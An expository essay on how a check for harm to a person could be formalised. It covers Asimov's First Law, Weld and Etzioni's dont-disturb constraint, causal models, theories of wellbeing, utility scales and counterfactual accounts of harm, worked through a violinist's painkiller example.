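# Judging whether an action will harm a person: formal models of wellbeing and their substitutes

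## What has to be known before an action can be called harmful

A harm check is any procedure for judging whether, or how probably, a proposed action will harm a particular person. Doctors run such checks before they prescribe, engineers before they release a machine, and courts after something has gone wrong. Most people manage without a theory, but writing the check down for a regulator or a computer program is difficult because harm to a person is a loss of wellbeing (how well the person's life goes for that person), and nobody has produced a complete formal model of human wellbeing.

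In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) found more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the European Union's proposal for an AI act, and noted that people the European Commission consulted had asked for a definition. They also quote the philosopher Bradley, who calls the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble" and thinks better-behaved notions should replace it. They still try to define harm because an automated system, unlike a human driver or surgeon, has no informal grasp of it to fall back on.

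A driver can check "do not exceed 50 km/h" against a speedometer. "Do not harm people" comes with no instrument, and anyone who wants to check it needs four things:

1. A measure of wellbeing, which ranks one state of the person as better or worse than another.
2. A prediction of what the action will do to the person's body and mind.
3. A baseline, the situation with which the check compares the predicted one. "Worse off" always means worse off than something.
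4. A rule for uncertainty and size, which fixes how probable and how large a loss must be before the action counts as harmful.

### Asimov's First Law

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out three laws for robots in his 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids robots to injure people, and a further clause forbids them to let anyone come to harm through inaction. This law outranks the other two, which concern obedience and self-preservation. Asimov spent a good part of his career writing stories in which the First Law proves to be an incomplete instruction.

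In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot finds that it will hurt people whether it tells them something or keeps quiet. Hurt feelings count as harm for this robot, but the law against harming people gives it no way to rank one hurt against another. Every option violates the law, and the robot's mind collapses. In Asimov's later novel *The Robots of Dawn*, advanced robots can work out which of two actions does more harm, and they pick at random when the two tie.

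In *The Naked Sun*, a detective points out that a robot will put poison in someone's food if nobody has told it that the substance is poison. A murderer could also divide the job among several robots so that none of them could foresee the result. The detective rewords the robots' law against harming humans to cover only what a robot does "to its knowledge". Every real harm check has the same large limitation, because it can catch only harm that somebody has predicted.

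The plot of "Little Lost Robot" (1947) depends on how the First Law treats uncertain harm. People at a research site work in low doses of radiation, which are safe for them if they leave in time but destroy robot brains. The robots keep rushing in to rescue people who are in no danger, because a person *might* forget to leave, and the First Law sets no probability below which a risk can be ignored. The engineers respond by cutting the clause about inaction. A robot could then let go of a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it can catch the weight, and decide not to catch it. Letting go injures nobody as long as the robot can still make the catch, and failing to catch the weight is inaction, which the shortened law permits.

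The clause about inaction also lacks a baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, ask what "allow to come to harm" means in the later version of the law, which protects humanity as a whole. It could mean causing harm by doing nothing or merely failing to help. The answer depends on what one thinks the person was entitled to expect, which the law doesn't specify.

The same gap exists outside fiction. Beckers and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take over, and the crash is 8 seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. The collision would have injured him much more severely, so by that comparison, steering into the fence left him better off. Bob believes he would have managed to swerve if the car had alerted him. Compared with that outcome, the car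 harmed him. Both comparisons can use the same facts about the fence and the injury.

### A First Law for software

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn Asimov's First Law into something a program could run. They were concerned with more ordinary accidents than Asimov's, such as a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, or a software agent that is told to free up disk space and deletes irreplaceable files.

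Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent what they call an explicit model of harm, in the form of a utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes that are better for the person or, in another common usage, for outcomes that the person prefers. (These differ whenever people want things that are bad for them.) They set this option aside because it could require too much computation. An agent with a utility function looks for the best plan, and in the worst case it must examine every plan to find it. They wanted an agent that would accept any plan that reached the goal and broke no constraint.

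Their main constraint is called *dont-disturb*. A person writes down a condition C, and a plan respects dont-disturb(C) if, after every step, C still holds of every object it held of when the person gave the command. A weaker constraint, *restore*, applies only at the end of the plan, so the agent may violate the condition along the way if it makes it true again by the end. The user's orders take priority over restore but not over dont-disturb.

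For the disk, the condition is that each item either exists as a file or has a copy on tape. Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex, which has no copy. This would break the condition. The planner has four possible responses to such a threat, but the first two don't apply here. It can ignore the threat if the effect was already true at the start, but paper.tex still exists. If an action has its bad effect only under certain circumstances, the planner can make sure those circumstances do not arise, but deletion is unconditional. It can copy the file to tape first, which satisfies the condition. Failing that, it must refuse the deletion and look for another way to free the space.

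This works, but its measure of harm is a hand-written list of sentences. The sentences are unranked, so losing one file and losing a thousand are equally forbidden. The list also covers only what its writer thought of. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims to show from information theory that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Even if that is right, an incomplete list still protects the files it covers.

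Weld and Etzioni avoid the problem of prediction by assuming that their agent has complete and correct information, that every action has a fully predictable effect, and that nothing in the world changes unless the agent changes it. The last assumption also supports their choice of baseline, which is the state of the world at the moment of the command. If only the agent can change the world, a later state that is no worse than the baseline is also no worse than it would have been without the agent. But people heal and age while nobody does anything to them, so the two comparisons can give different results. A man who is bleeding when the command arrives may bleed to death without any violation of dont-disturb, because the agent has not made any condition false that was true at the start.

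Weld and Etzioni's model has no rule for uncertainty, since it treats nothing as uncertain, and no rule for the size of a harm. Applied to a patient's unbroken skin, dont-disturb would forbid all surgery. Restore would allow an operation that ends with a closed wound, but it would also let any order from the user override the protection of the patient's skin. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that achieving a goal can require some harm, but they leave open how much is acceptable and whether an agent can handle trade-offs without computationally demanding utility calculations. They are also wary of the part of Asimov's law that forbids allowing harm through inaction. An agent that protected people from themselves might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working, and they guess that users would find it extremely annoying.

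*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude AI models to behave, takes nearly the opposite approach. It lists physical, psychological, financial and societal harms, among others, and Anthropic asks the model to "weigh the benefits and costs and make a judgment call". The factors include the probability of harm, its severity and reversibility, and how much difference the model's own action makes, which is less when, for instance, the information is already freely available. These are recognisably the same ingredients, without the numbers. Anthropic prefers judgement because rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and accepts that this makes the model's behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. Anyone who wants to verify the model's decision afterwards still has to supply the missing numbers.

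### The violinist

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man has chronic pain that he rates at 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. His doctor offers him a drug that will bring it down to 3. The drug also dulls his mood and concentration, so he gives up the violin. Does the drug harm him?

Plainly it harms him in one respect and helps him in another. The question is whether he is worse off overall, and a small model shows what an answer would take. A structural causal model is a set of equations saying how each variable depends on its causes. Beckers and colleagues separate the variables that the equations determine from those whose values come from outside the model. For the violinist the equations might look like this, with "drug" equal to 1 if he takes it and 0 if he does not, and with numbers for mood and concentration as invented as the man:

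- pain = 6 − 3 × drug
- mood = 6 − 1 × drug
- concentration = 8 − s × drug
- violin = 1 if concentration is at least 6, otherwise 0

The quantity s, whose value is set outside the model, is how strongly the drug dulls a given patient's concentration. For this man it is 3. To find out what an action does, one sets "drug" directly to the chosen value, leaves the other equations unchanged and calculates the results. With the drug his pain is 3, his concentration is 5, and he stops playing. Without it his pain is 6, his concentration is 8, and he plays. These are his two potential outcomes, meaning what would happen to him under each action, whether or not anyone takes it. Only one of them will happen, so if he takes the drug and stops playing, no observation can settle whether stiff fingers would have stopped him that year anyway. The model's answer to that question is only as reliable as its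 equations.

A model of the body much more detailed than these coarse equations is a long way off. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, criticises proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI, in which a program would prove a system safe against a formal description of the world. He points out that in 2022 researchers simulated one minimal cell of 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A critical reply to his post objects that the proposals were about narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make certain pathogens. The reply's point also holds in medicine. The violinist's doctor can do without a model of every cell, because she needs to know whether his concentration will fall below the level he needs to play, and she may learn a good deal about that by trying him on a low dose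 for a few weeks.

The model still lacks a utility function. One candidate adds up freedom from pain, mood and music:

utility = (10 − pain) + mood + v × violin

Here v is how much playing is worth to him, in points of pain relief. He scores 4 + 6 + v = 10 + v without the drug and 7 + 5 = 12 with it. Compared with not taking it, taking the drug harms him if v is greater than 2 and benefits him if v is less than 2. No blood test or brain scan can measure v. Adding the scores is also a judgement, because it assumes that a point of mood can offset a point of pain.

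Now suppose that v is 4 and the doctor does not know s. She thinks there is a 30% chance that s is 3, which would leave him 2 points worse off than without the drug, and a 70% chance that it is 1, in which case his concentration stays at 7, he keeps playing, and he ends up 2 points better off. The expected change is 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 2 = +0.8. The rule for uncertainty is needed to decide whether a prescription with a positive expected change and a 30% chance of leaving him worse off counts as harmful, because the arithmetic alone cannot settle this.

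In practice the clinic will probably skip all this and record his pain score. The score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for wellbeing, which people cannot measure directly. By this proxy he is better off, because his score fell from 6 to 3. But a proxy can mislead even when nobody tries to game it. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a rescue-robotics researcher recalls a colleague who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot was avoiding sources of heat, so it would have mistaken a warm radiator for a person and might have failed to detect someone in a well-insulated suit.

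A proxy stops tracking what it stood for once it is used as a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. While a clinic merely records pain scores, a falling score is decent evidence that a patient is doing better, because most of what relieves pain also lets people get on with their lives. If the clinic's funding comes to depend on the scores, its doctors have a reason to choose whatever lowers them, including drugs that do so while harming the parts of a patient's life that the scores leave out. The clinic would then record the violinist's treatment as a success because it lowered the pain score.

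Some of what the doctor needs to know to decide the case is factual, even if it is hard to find out. This includes how much the drug will reduce the man's pain, how much it will dull him, and whether the dulling is why he stops playing. The doctor also needs to know whether the man's concentration will return if he stops taking the drug, what his pain and his playing would be like in two years without it, and whether there is another treatment.

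Other parts are value judgements, which more data will not settle. Somebody has to decide whether the man's wellbeing consists in how he feels, in getting what he wants, or in having certain good things in his life whether he wants them or not. They also have to decide whether to compare his life on the drug with his life untreated, his life before the pain began, or his life on the best available alternative, and how much loss, at what probability, is enough to count as harm. The man's own opinion involves both fact and value. The doctor can learn by asking him that he would rather have the violin than three points of pain relief. Whether that preference settles what is good for him is a value judgement, and he may see it differently after a year on the drug.

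## Deciding what a person's wellbeing consists of

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, which Parfit (1984) described in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists hold that the best life for a person is the happiest one, and desire theorists that it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

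Anyone who builds a harm check on one of these theories has to know which variables to record, how to combine the moments of a life into a total, and what evidence would determine the variables' values.

### Pleasure and pain

A hedonist's model needs only one kind of variable, which is how pleasant or painful the person's experience is at each moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured an experience by its intensity and duration. A life's total wellbeing is then the sum of its experiences, with pains counted as negative. For the violinist, this model would keep the equations for pain and mood and drop the one for the violin, because playing matters only for how it makes him feel.

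It is not clear what a numerical rating of pleasure or pain measures. Parfit lists the pleasures of satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. He finds no quality that they all share, and suggests that they are alike only in that people want them while they are having them. He calls this view preference-hedonism, and it implies that the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers. Sigmund Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. A preference-hedonist accepts that this was the better state for Freud, although a pain scale would have rated it worse.

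The timing of the question also matters. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, Alexandrova describes a dispute between psychologists who wanted to capture people's raw experience and those who wanted people's judgements of their lives as a whole. The two approaches led to different answers even about how painful a colonoscopy is overall.

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked while she floated in a tank, believing that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things as well as feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that people did not make. If only experience mattered to wellbeing, someone who refused for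 her own sake would be making a mistake.

In 1989 he gave a version that needs no technology. A man takes pride in his art, his marriage and his children. The critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs, his children detest him, and he never finds out. Few parents would want this life for their child. A hedonist's model rates it the same as a life in which the admiration and love are real, because every variable in the model has the same value in both. Used to check for harm, the model would classify as harmless any lie that the victim never discovers and that never changes how she feels.

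In defence of hedonism, Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, argues that the deceived life does rank high in wellbeing, and that people mark it down because it ranks poorly on other scales, such as dignity, virtue or achievement. Other defenders try to explain the intuition away. People who value their activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure from them than people who chase pleasure directly, so we would expect people to be attached to real achievement even if hedonism were true. The central question is what a refusal to plug in is evidence of. Nozick lets everyone else plug in too, which rules out the explanation that a person refuses because others need her. His question about what we would wish for our children gets closer to wellbeing, since it asks what we want for somebody else's sake, but parents also want their children to be admirable.

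Adding up the wellbeing in each moment of a life also causes problems. Suppose a soul waiting to be born can choose between eighty years of very fulfilling human life and the life of an oyster, which feels faint pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. If the human life scores 100 a year and the oyster's scores 0.01, the oyster's total passes the human's after 800,000 years. Some hedonists accept that the oyster's life is then better. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are better in kind, so no amount of the lower sort outweighs them. Nozick adds that most people would prefer a life that gets happier to one that gets less happy, even if the total is somewhat lower. A model that respected this preference would have to score a bad year partly by when in the life it came.

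### Getting what one wants

The experience machine troubles desire theorists less, because a woman who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. But their model has to be much larger, because it must include what a person wants, how strongly and when, and also the state of the world outside her, which determines whether most of her desires are fulfilled. Her choices and her answers to questions are imperfect evidence of what she wants. Desires for things she wants only as a means to something else don't count towards her wellbeing. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a skiing trip. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good.

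Fulfilling a person's desire does not always seem to make their life go better. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. It is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's own life go better. One remedy is to count only a person's desires about their own life. Parfit applies this to an exile who has lost contact with his children. On this view, the exile's life does not go worse if an avalanche kills one of them. But it does go worse if their lives fail because of mistakes he made in raising them, even if he has died by then, because he wanted to be a successful parent.

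That remedy seems to exclude too much, since people can want their team to win as intently as they want anything for themselves. Heathwood would count a desire only if the person believes that it has come true, so the stranger's recovery does nothing for Parfit until somebody tells him. The total is then simple to write down:

wellbeing in a life = (strength of all desires the person believes she is getting) − (strength of all desires she believes she is not getting)

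Each desire must be for something the person wants for its own sake, and she must hold the belief at the same time as the desire. Heathwood also argues that being pleased about something is wanting it while believing that one has it, which would make this theory identical to a form of hedonism. The theory would also make modelling easier, because the model would have to represent only the person's mind. But it again counts the deceived man as well off, because he believes that all his most important desires have come true. Heathwood's condition also rules out the philosopher James Griffin's view that someone could be worse off for losing an inheritance to a cheat even if she had never expected it and never learned of the theft.

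People also want things that are bad for them. Heathwood describes someone who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many desire theorists respond by counting what a person would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the facts except those about what is good. This requires a model of a mind that nobody has observed. Griffin also points out that his fully informed self might want caviar, while the actual Griffin would gain nothing from it. One can ask instead what the informed self would want *for* the actual one, but the informed self might despise him. Stipulating that the informed self wants only what is good for the actual one makes the definition of wellbeing circular.

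Heathwood thinks the pie example requires none of this. Eating the pie is good in itself for the man, because he wants it, but bad for him overall, because it will make him ill and frustrate many of his later desires. This answer suits a harm check, which has to predict consequences anyway. It does not help with desires that have no bad consequences but seem pointless. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who wants to spend her life counting blades of grass. If she understands her alternatives and still prefers counting, a desire theorist must accept that counting is best for her, as some do.

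Parfit gives a harder case for theories that measure wellbeing by adding up fulfilled desires. He imagines injecting someone with a drug that gives no pleasure but makes her wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which she can always have at once. If that desire has a strength of 8 and her frustrated wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3, subtracting one from the other implies that addicting her improves her life by 5 points a day. Ignoring every desire that a person would rather not have doesn't solve the problem, because someone in agony would rather not have the desire for it to end, and that desire has to count.

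Parfit answers this by counting only *global* desires, which concern a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict would prefer a life without the addiction, so on this view that life is better for her. By the same test, Parfit prefers fifty splendid years to an endless life that is barely worth living, even though summing satisfied desires would eventually favour the endless life. But some people have no global desires, and infants cannot form them. The Happier Lives Institute argues that life satisfaction theories of wellbeing are global desire theories, in which case they share this problem. In *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being?* (2019), Heathwood instead counts only desires in which the person is genuinely attracted to the thing, not merely disposed to pursue it. This might exclude the addict's cravings and keep an infant's desire for milk.

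Actions can also change what people want. Parfit considers an evening when he could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and would never regret either choice. If his actual preference afterwards determined which evening was better, whichever he chose would be the better one. He concludes that we must also count the preferences he would have had if he had chosen the other option, and compare their strength. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have read the play, the play gives him the better evening. So the model has to treat a person's desires as potential outcomes, just as it does pain and concentration, and we can't ask him about the desires he would have had under the option he didn't choose.

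### People who have adapted to deprivation

Suppose a girl's family takes her out of school when she is eight. At thirty she has no wish for an education, enjoys her days, and tells an interviewer that she lacks nothing. Under a model that tracks only her feelings, or only whether she is getting what she wants, she is doing well, and losing her schooling was at most a temporary harm that ended when she stopped minding. Heathwood concedes that the desire theory may be unable to explain why her situation seems unfortunate.

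Hedonists and desire theorists can reply that we should compare her life with the one she would have had if she had stayed at school. She might have enjoyed that life more. She might also have valued her education much more strongly than she values anything now, and Parfit's rule about preferences in both alternatives would count this. An informed-desire theorist can ask what she would want if she fully understood what she had missed. These replies work if the other life would have contained more enjoyment or stronger desires that were fulfilled. But if a woman would have been equally happy and satisfied either way, no further facts about her feelings or desires can settle whether she has lost anything.

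Adaptation can hide a loss of wellbeing, but it can also make up for one. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love swimming may have recovered much of the wellbeing he lost. A harm check that ignored all adaptation would overestimate the lasting harm to him.

### Lists of goods

An objective list theorist can say that the woman has lost something, because knowledge is good for her whatever she thinks of it. Parfit's sample list of goods also includes rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and being aware of true beauty. His list of bad things includes betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty or dignity, so the contentedly deceived man is badly off in several respects.

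A model built on a list needs a variable for every item. Many items are easier to observe than feelings, since an interviewer can find out whether somebody can read or has friends. List theorists rely on reflective judgement to decide what belongs on the list and how much each item weighs, because observation does not establish either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article points out that hedonists and desire theorists ultimately rely on reflective judgement too. The modeller must also choose how to combine the items into a total. One could score each item every year and add up the scores, or treat some items, such as raising a child well, as achievements of the life as a whole.

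Capability theorists would list what people are able to do and be, whether or not they do it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* traces the idea to *Equality of What?*, a lecture the economist Amartya Sen gave at Stanford in 1979. A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but could choose to eat. A capability model therefore has to include options that people never take.

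The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a list of ten central capabilities. They include life, bodily health, bodily integrity, emotional health and practical reason (*Harvard Human Rights Journal*). In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, she argues that the capabilities approach can support a conception of justice only if it specifies a definite set. Sen and others think that every list should remain open to revision, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*. Nussbaum does not offer her list as a full account of how well people's lives go, because her political liberalism requires her to refrain from giving one, as she explains in *Creating Capabilities*. A harm check that used her list could detect that someone had fallen below a decent minimum, but it could miss many harms that leave a person above it.

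The usual complaint against list theories is that they count things as good for a person even if he does not care for them. Suppose a man's family fills his evenings with chamber music, which bores him. The philosopher Peter Railton holds that something is good for a person only if he would find it at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware, and this man may not find chamber music attractive even then. A list theorist can insist that the music does him some good anyway. She can also put autonomy on the list, so that forcing the concerts on him reduces his wellbeing in one respect. Or she can point out that a view about what is good for him does not give anyone permission to impose it. A capability theorist can answer the complaint more easily, because her view requires only that the man be *able* to go to concerts.

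Parfit ends his appendix with a hybrid theory. Pleasure in worthless things may have no value, and neither may knowledge, love or beauty if the person takes no pleasure in them. People would then benefit only from having both together. Heathwood suggests giving every state of affairs a number for how much it deserves to be wanted. One could multiply this by how strongly the person wants or enjoys it, so that the result is zero if either number is zero. The bored man then gains nothing from his concerts. But if a woman is so depressed that she wants and enjoys nothing, her friendships also score zero, and losing them would not count as a harm to her until she recovered.

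### What a number for wellbeing requires

The violinist's doctor averaged the scores of the possible outcomes and got an expected change of +0.8. An *ordinal* scale gives only the order of the outcomes, so any other numbers in the same order are equally correct. Averaging needs a *cardinal* scale, which also fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, as a temperature scale does. With playing worth 4 points, the doctor's three outcomes scored 12 (on the drug, no longer playing), 14 (untreated) and 16 (on the drug, still playing). Replacing the 12 with 0 keeps the same order, but the expected change becomes −2.8, the average of a 30% chance of losing 14 points and a 70% chance of gaining 2. If the scale is only ordinal, both sets of scores are equally correct, so neither average is meaningful.

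In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get a cardinal scale from a person's choices between gambles. In the usual modern statement, her preferences have to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
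- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to an otherwise identical gamble with the same chance of B.

If her preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as she does. Only its zero point and unit are arbitrary.

This utility need not measure wellbeing. Suppose the violinist would accept the drug only if it had at least an 80% chance of leaving him able to play. If relief with the violin has a utility of 1 and relief without it has a utility of 0, staying untreated has a utility of 0.8, whereas the doctor's scores put it halfway between the other two. She may have undervalued his music. If playing is worth 10 points, relief without the violin scores 12, staying untreated scores 20 and relief with the violin scores 22, so staying untreated is 80% of the way from the worst outcome to the best.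 Or playing may be worth 4 points, as she assumed, and he is cautious about gambling with his own wellbeing. His choices between gambles fit both explanations. He might even be thinking of the other members of his quartet, in which case the utility isn't a measure of his wellbeing at all.

Completeness is doubtful when the goods are very different. The violinist may be unable to say whether the relief is worth more to him than the music. The two need not be equal in value, because then a slightly better painkiller would tip the balance, and it might not. The philosopher T.M. Scanlon doubts that any theory will explain how to compare goods such as success in one's aims and personal relations, since so much depends on context. But people do make such comparisons, as when they consider a highly paid job far from their friends.

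A model can allow for this by giving v, the worth of playing, a range. If all anyone can say is that v lies between 1 and 5, the drug leaves the man anywhere from 1 point better off to 3 points worse off, and the check should return no verdict. It would still return a verdict of harm for a weaker drug that brought his pain down only to 5. The duller mood would cancel out the relief and he would lose the music as well, leaving him worse off at every value in the range. Mill's higher pleasures violate continuity instead, because on his view no prospect of extra lower pleasure could justify even a tiny risk to the higher kind.

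Death raises a separate problem, because comparing lives of different lengths depends on where the scale's zero is. Suppose the violinist would live 20 more years untreated, at 14 points a year, or 24 years on the drug, at 12. The totals are 280 and 288, so the drug is better. But a cardinal scale permits subtracting 10 from every yearly score, which changes the totals to 80 and 48 and makes the drug worse. To settle which is right, somebody has to judge what quality of life would be neither better nor worse for him than no life at all, and set that to zero. Unrelenting agony would fall below it. A theorist who sums moments can then measure the harm of death by the wellbeing in the years the person loses.

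### The violinist again

Suppose everyone agrees that if the violinist takes the drug, his pain will fall by 3 points, his mood will fall by 1, and he will give up playing. Today he prefers the violin to the relief. If he takes the drug, after a year he will have stopped missing the violin and will be mildly glad he took the drug. If he refuses it, after a year he will be very glad he refused.

| What the check counts | Does the drug leave him worse off? |
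|---|---|
| His pain and mood | No, he is better off by 2 points |
| His preference today | Yes |
| His preference after a year on the drug | No |
| The strength of his preferences in both lives, as Parfit proposes | Yes |
| A list that includes relief from pain and the use of developed abilities | Yes, if the music outweighs the relief |
| Whether he is able to play | Only if he could not recover the ability by stopping the drug |
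| Worthwhile activities that he also wants or enjoys | Yes, if the music he would have loved outweighs the relief |

Most of these checks could use the doctor's original equation for utility, but theorists disagree about how to set v. A hedonist sets it to zero if the mood score already includes whatever pleasure the man gets from playing. A desire theorist bases it on how strongly the man wants to play, and has to decide at what date and in which of his possible lives to measure that desire. A list theorist bases it on how much music contributes to a human life.

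### Whether every setting needs the same concept

Alexandrova once expected philosophers to define wellbeing for scientists to measure, but she came to think that this division of labour was wrong. Philosophers have no single theory to offer, and their theories are too general for anyone to deduce whether, for instance, a quality-of-life questionnaire for diabetes patients measures the right thing. In an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, she asks for definitions that are reasonably simple and fit the project's purpose.

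Alexandrova also thinks that the word "wellbeing" changes its meaning from one setting to another. Fletcher (2019), in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, quotes her example of a heavily pregnant woman called Masha who has fallen on the ice. A passer-by asks how Masha is doing, and is right to think that she is doing well if she is not in terrible pain and can get home. A close friend who asks wants to know whether Masha is depressed and whether she is fulfilling her hopes, and concludes that she is not doing well. A social worker checking on her as a new parent sees that she has money and people to count on, and judges that she is doing well. On Alexandrova's account, both the bar for doing well and the goods that count depend on who is asking and why.

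Fletcher accepts that the standard for doing well varies with context. A patient can be doing really well for someone who was in a bad accident last week, just as a child can be tall for a six-year-old. But he denies that the goods that make up wellbeing vary too. If pressed on whether she really knew that Masha's life was going well, the social worker would hardly reply that money and company are all there is to a good life. On Fletcher's account, she was checking for things that usually lead to wellbeing. This seems right about the social worker, whose job gives her a reason to look at resources whatever she thinks wellbeing is. Hawkins (2019), in *Diversity of Meaning and the Value of a Concept*, shares many of Alexandrova's concerns about philosophy but finds her stronger conclusions insufficiently motivated.

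The dispute affects what the violinist's pain clinic is entitled to claim. If Alexandrova is right, the clinic can truthfully record that he is doing well while his oldest friend truthfully says that he isn't, and nobody can say whether the drug harmed him until they know in which setting the question is being asked. If Fletcher is right, the clinic has measured one aspect of his wellbeing and could be wrong about the whole.

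## Choosing what the person's situation is compared with

Suppose the violinist's doctor and his oldest friend agree on exactly how well his life is going after a year on the drug. To judge whether the drug harmed him, they still need to choose something to compare that life with. His life before the prescription is a poor choice, because his pain might have changed over the year anyway. The dominant philosophical accounts of harm therefore compare his life with the one he would have had without the drug.

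### Worse off than without the act

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, sets out this *counterfactual comparative account* in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. An event harmed someone overall if she is better off in the world most like ours in which the event did not happen.

The philosopher Ben Bradley tests the account with a case in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body and would have killed him if he had still been alive. The account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, because he would have died anyway. Philosophers call such cases *preemption*, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Beckers and colleagues give an example in which a military drone has to choose whether to bomb a camp that may belong to refugees or to rebels who are about to massacre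 them. The drone bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'. The rebels would have killed them anyway, but few people would say that the drone did them no harm.

One remedy, based on a suggestion of Parfit's, is to say that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. If neither the heart attack nor the cannonball had happened, Batman would be alive. *Plural harm* argues that the best-known version of this idea, due to Neil Feit, is fatally flawed. Even if the idea works, it applies to the pair of events, and somebody checking an action usually wants to know whether that action itself is harmful.

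The account also has trouble with people who would otherwise have done something worse. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and if he hadn't, he would have sprayed both. The counterfactual test implies that he benefited Batman. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, instead uses how the person would have fared if the agent had left them alone as the baseline. This correctly implies that the Joker harmed Batman. But Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that this baseline fails when someone does several things at once. Suppose a man hands Bob a sandwich while treading hard on his foot. If Bob would have been better off with neither, handing him the sandwich counts as harming him. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, would compare acts only with the alternatives that bear on a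 particular question about the person's good, but someone still has to work out what that question is.

Comparing each act with whatever would have replaced it can also rank acts strangely. Suppose a father gives his daughter £90 and would otherwise have given her £100. On this account, he has harmed her. If he had given her £10, he would otherwise have given her nothing, so he would have benefited her. The harmful gift therefore leaves her £80 better off than the beneficial one. Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg object to the account because of results like this, and Feit (2022), in *How Harms Can Be Better than Benefits*, answers them by appealing to plural harm again.

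The gifts also show how hard it is to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. In the standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Defenders reply that the account applies only to events and that not giving a present isn't one, but Batman's decision to keep the clubs is an event. A nurse who never brings a diabetic patient his insulin would also pass a harm check that ignored all omissions.

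Sometimes the person has no other life to compare with. Gardner (2014) describes Barbara, who selects for poor health when she has a child. Her son Billy is unhealthy but has a life worth living, and he would never have existed if she had chosen otherwise. Existing is no worse for Billy than not existing, so by the counterfactual test Barbara hasn't harmed him. Many people still feel that she has wronged him in some way. Philosophers call the difficulty of justifying this feeling or explaining it away the *non-identity problem*.

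### Harm without a comparison

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman defines harm without comparing the person's situation with any other. On her account, a person harms someone by causing him pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Barbara harms Billy if she causes him to have a disease, and the heart attack harms Batman because it kills him, whatever the cannonball would have done. Robin suffers nothing on the list when Batman keeps the golf clubs.

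Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher who judges harm by the bad state itself, imagines that Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her from a fast-moving river. Shiffrin holds that the rescue harmed Betty, even though she would have drowned without it. If that is right, a surgeon harms every patient she cuts open, and the question is whether the harm is justified. A harm check built on this view would flag almost every operation, so it would need a second stage to decide which flags to ignore.

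Richens and colleagues object that harm does not always leave people in a bad state. If a thief steals half of someone's lottery winnings, the victim is still rich, but the thief has harmed her. They also doubt that these accounts avoid comparison. Harman's account depends on causation, and the formal tests for causation compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. According to *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, causal accounts also differ on whether a bad state is one that is bad in itself, one that is worse than the person's earlier state, or one that the person would be better off not being in. The last two definitions also involve a comparison.

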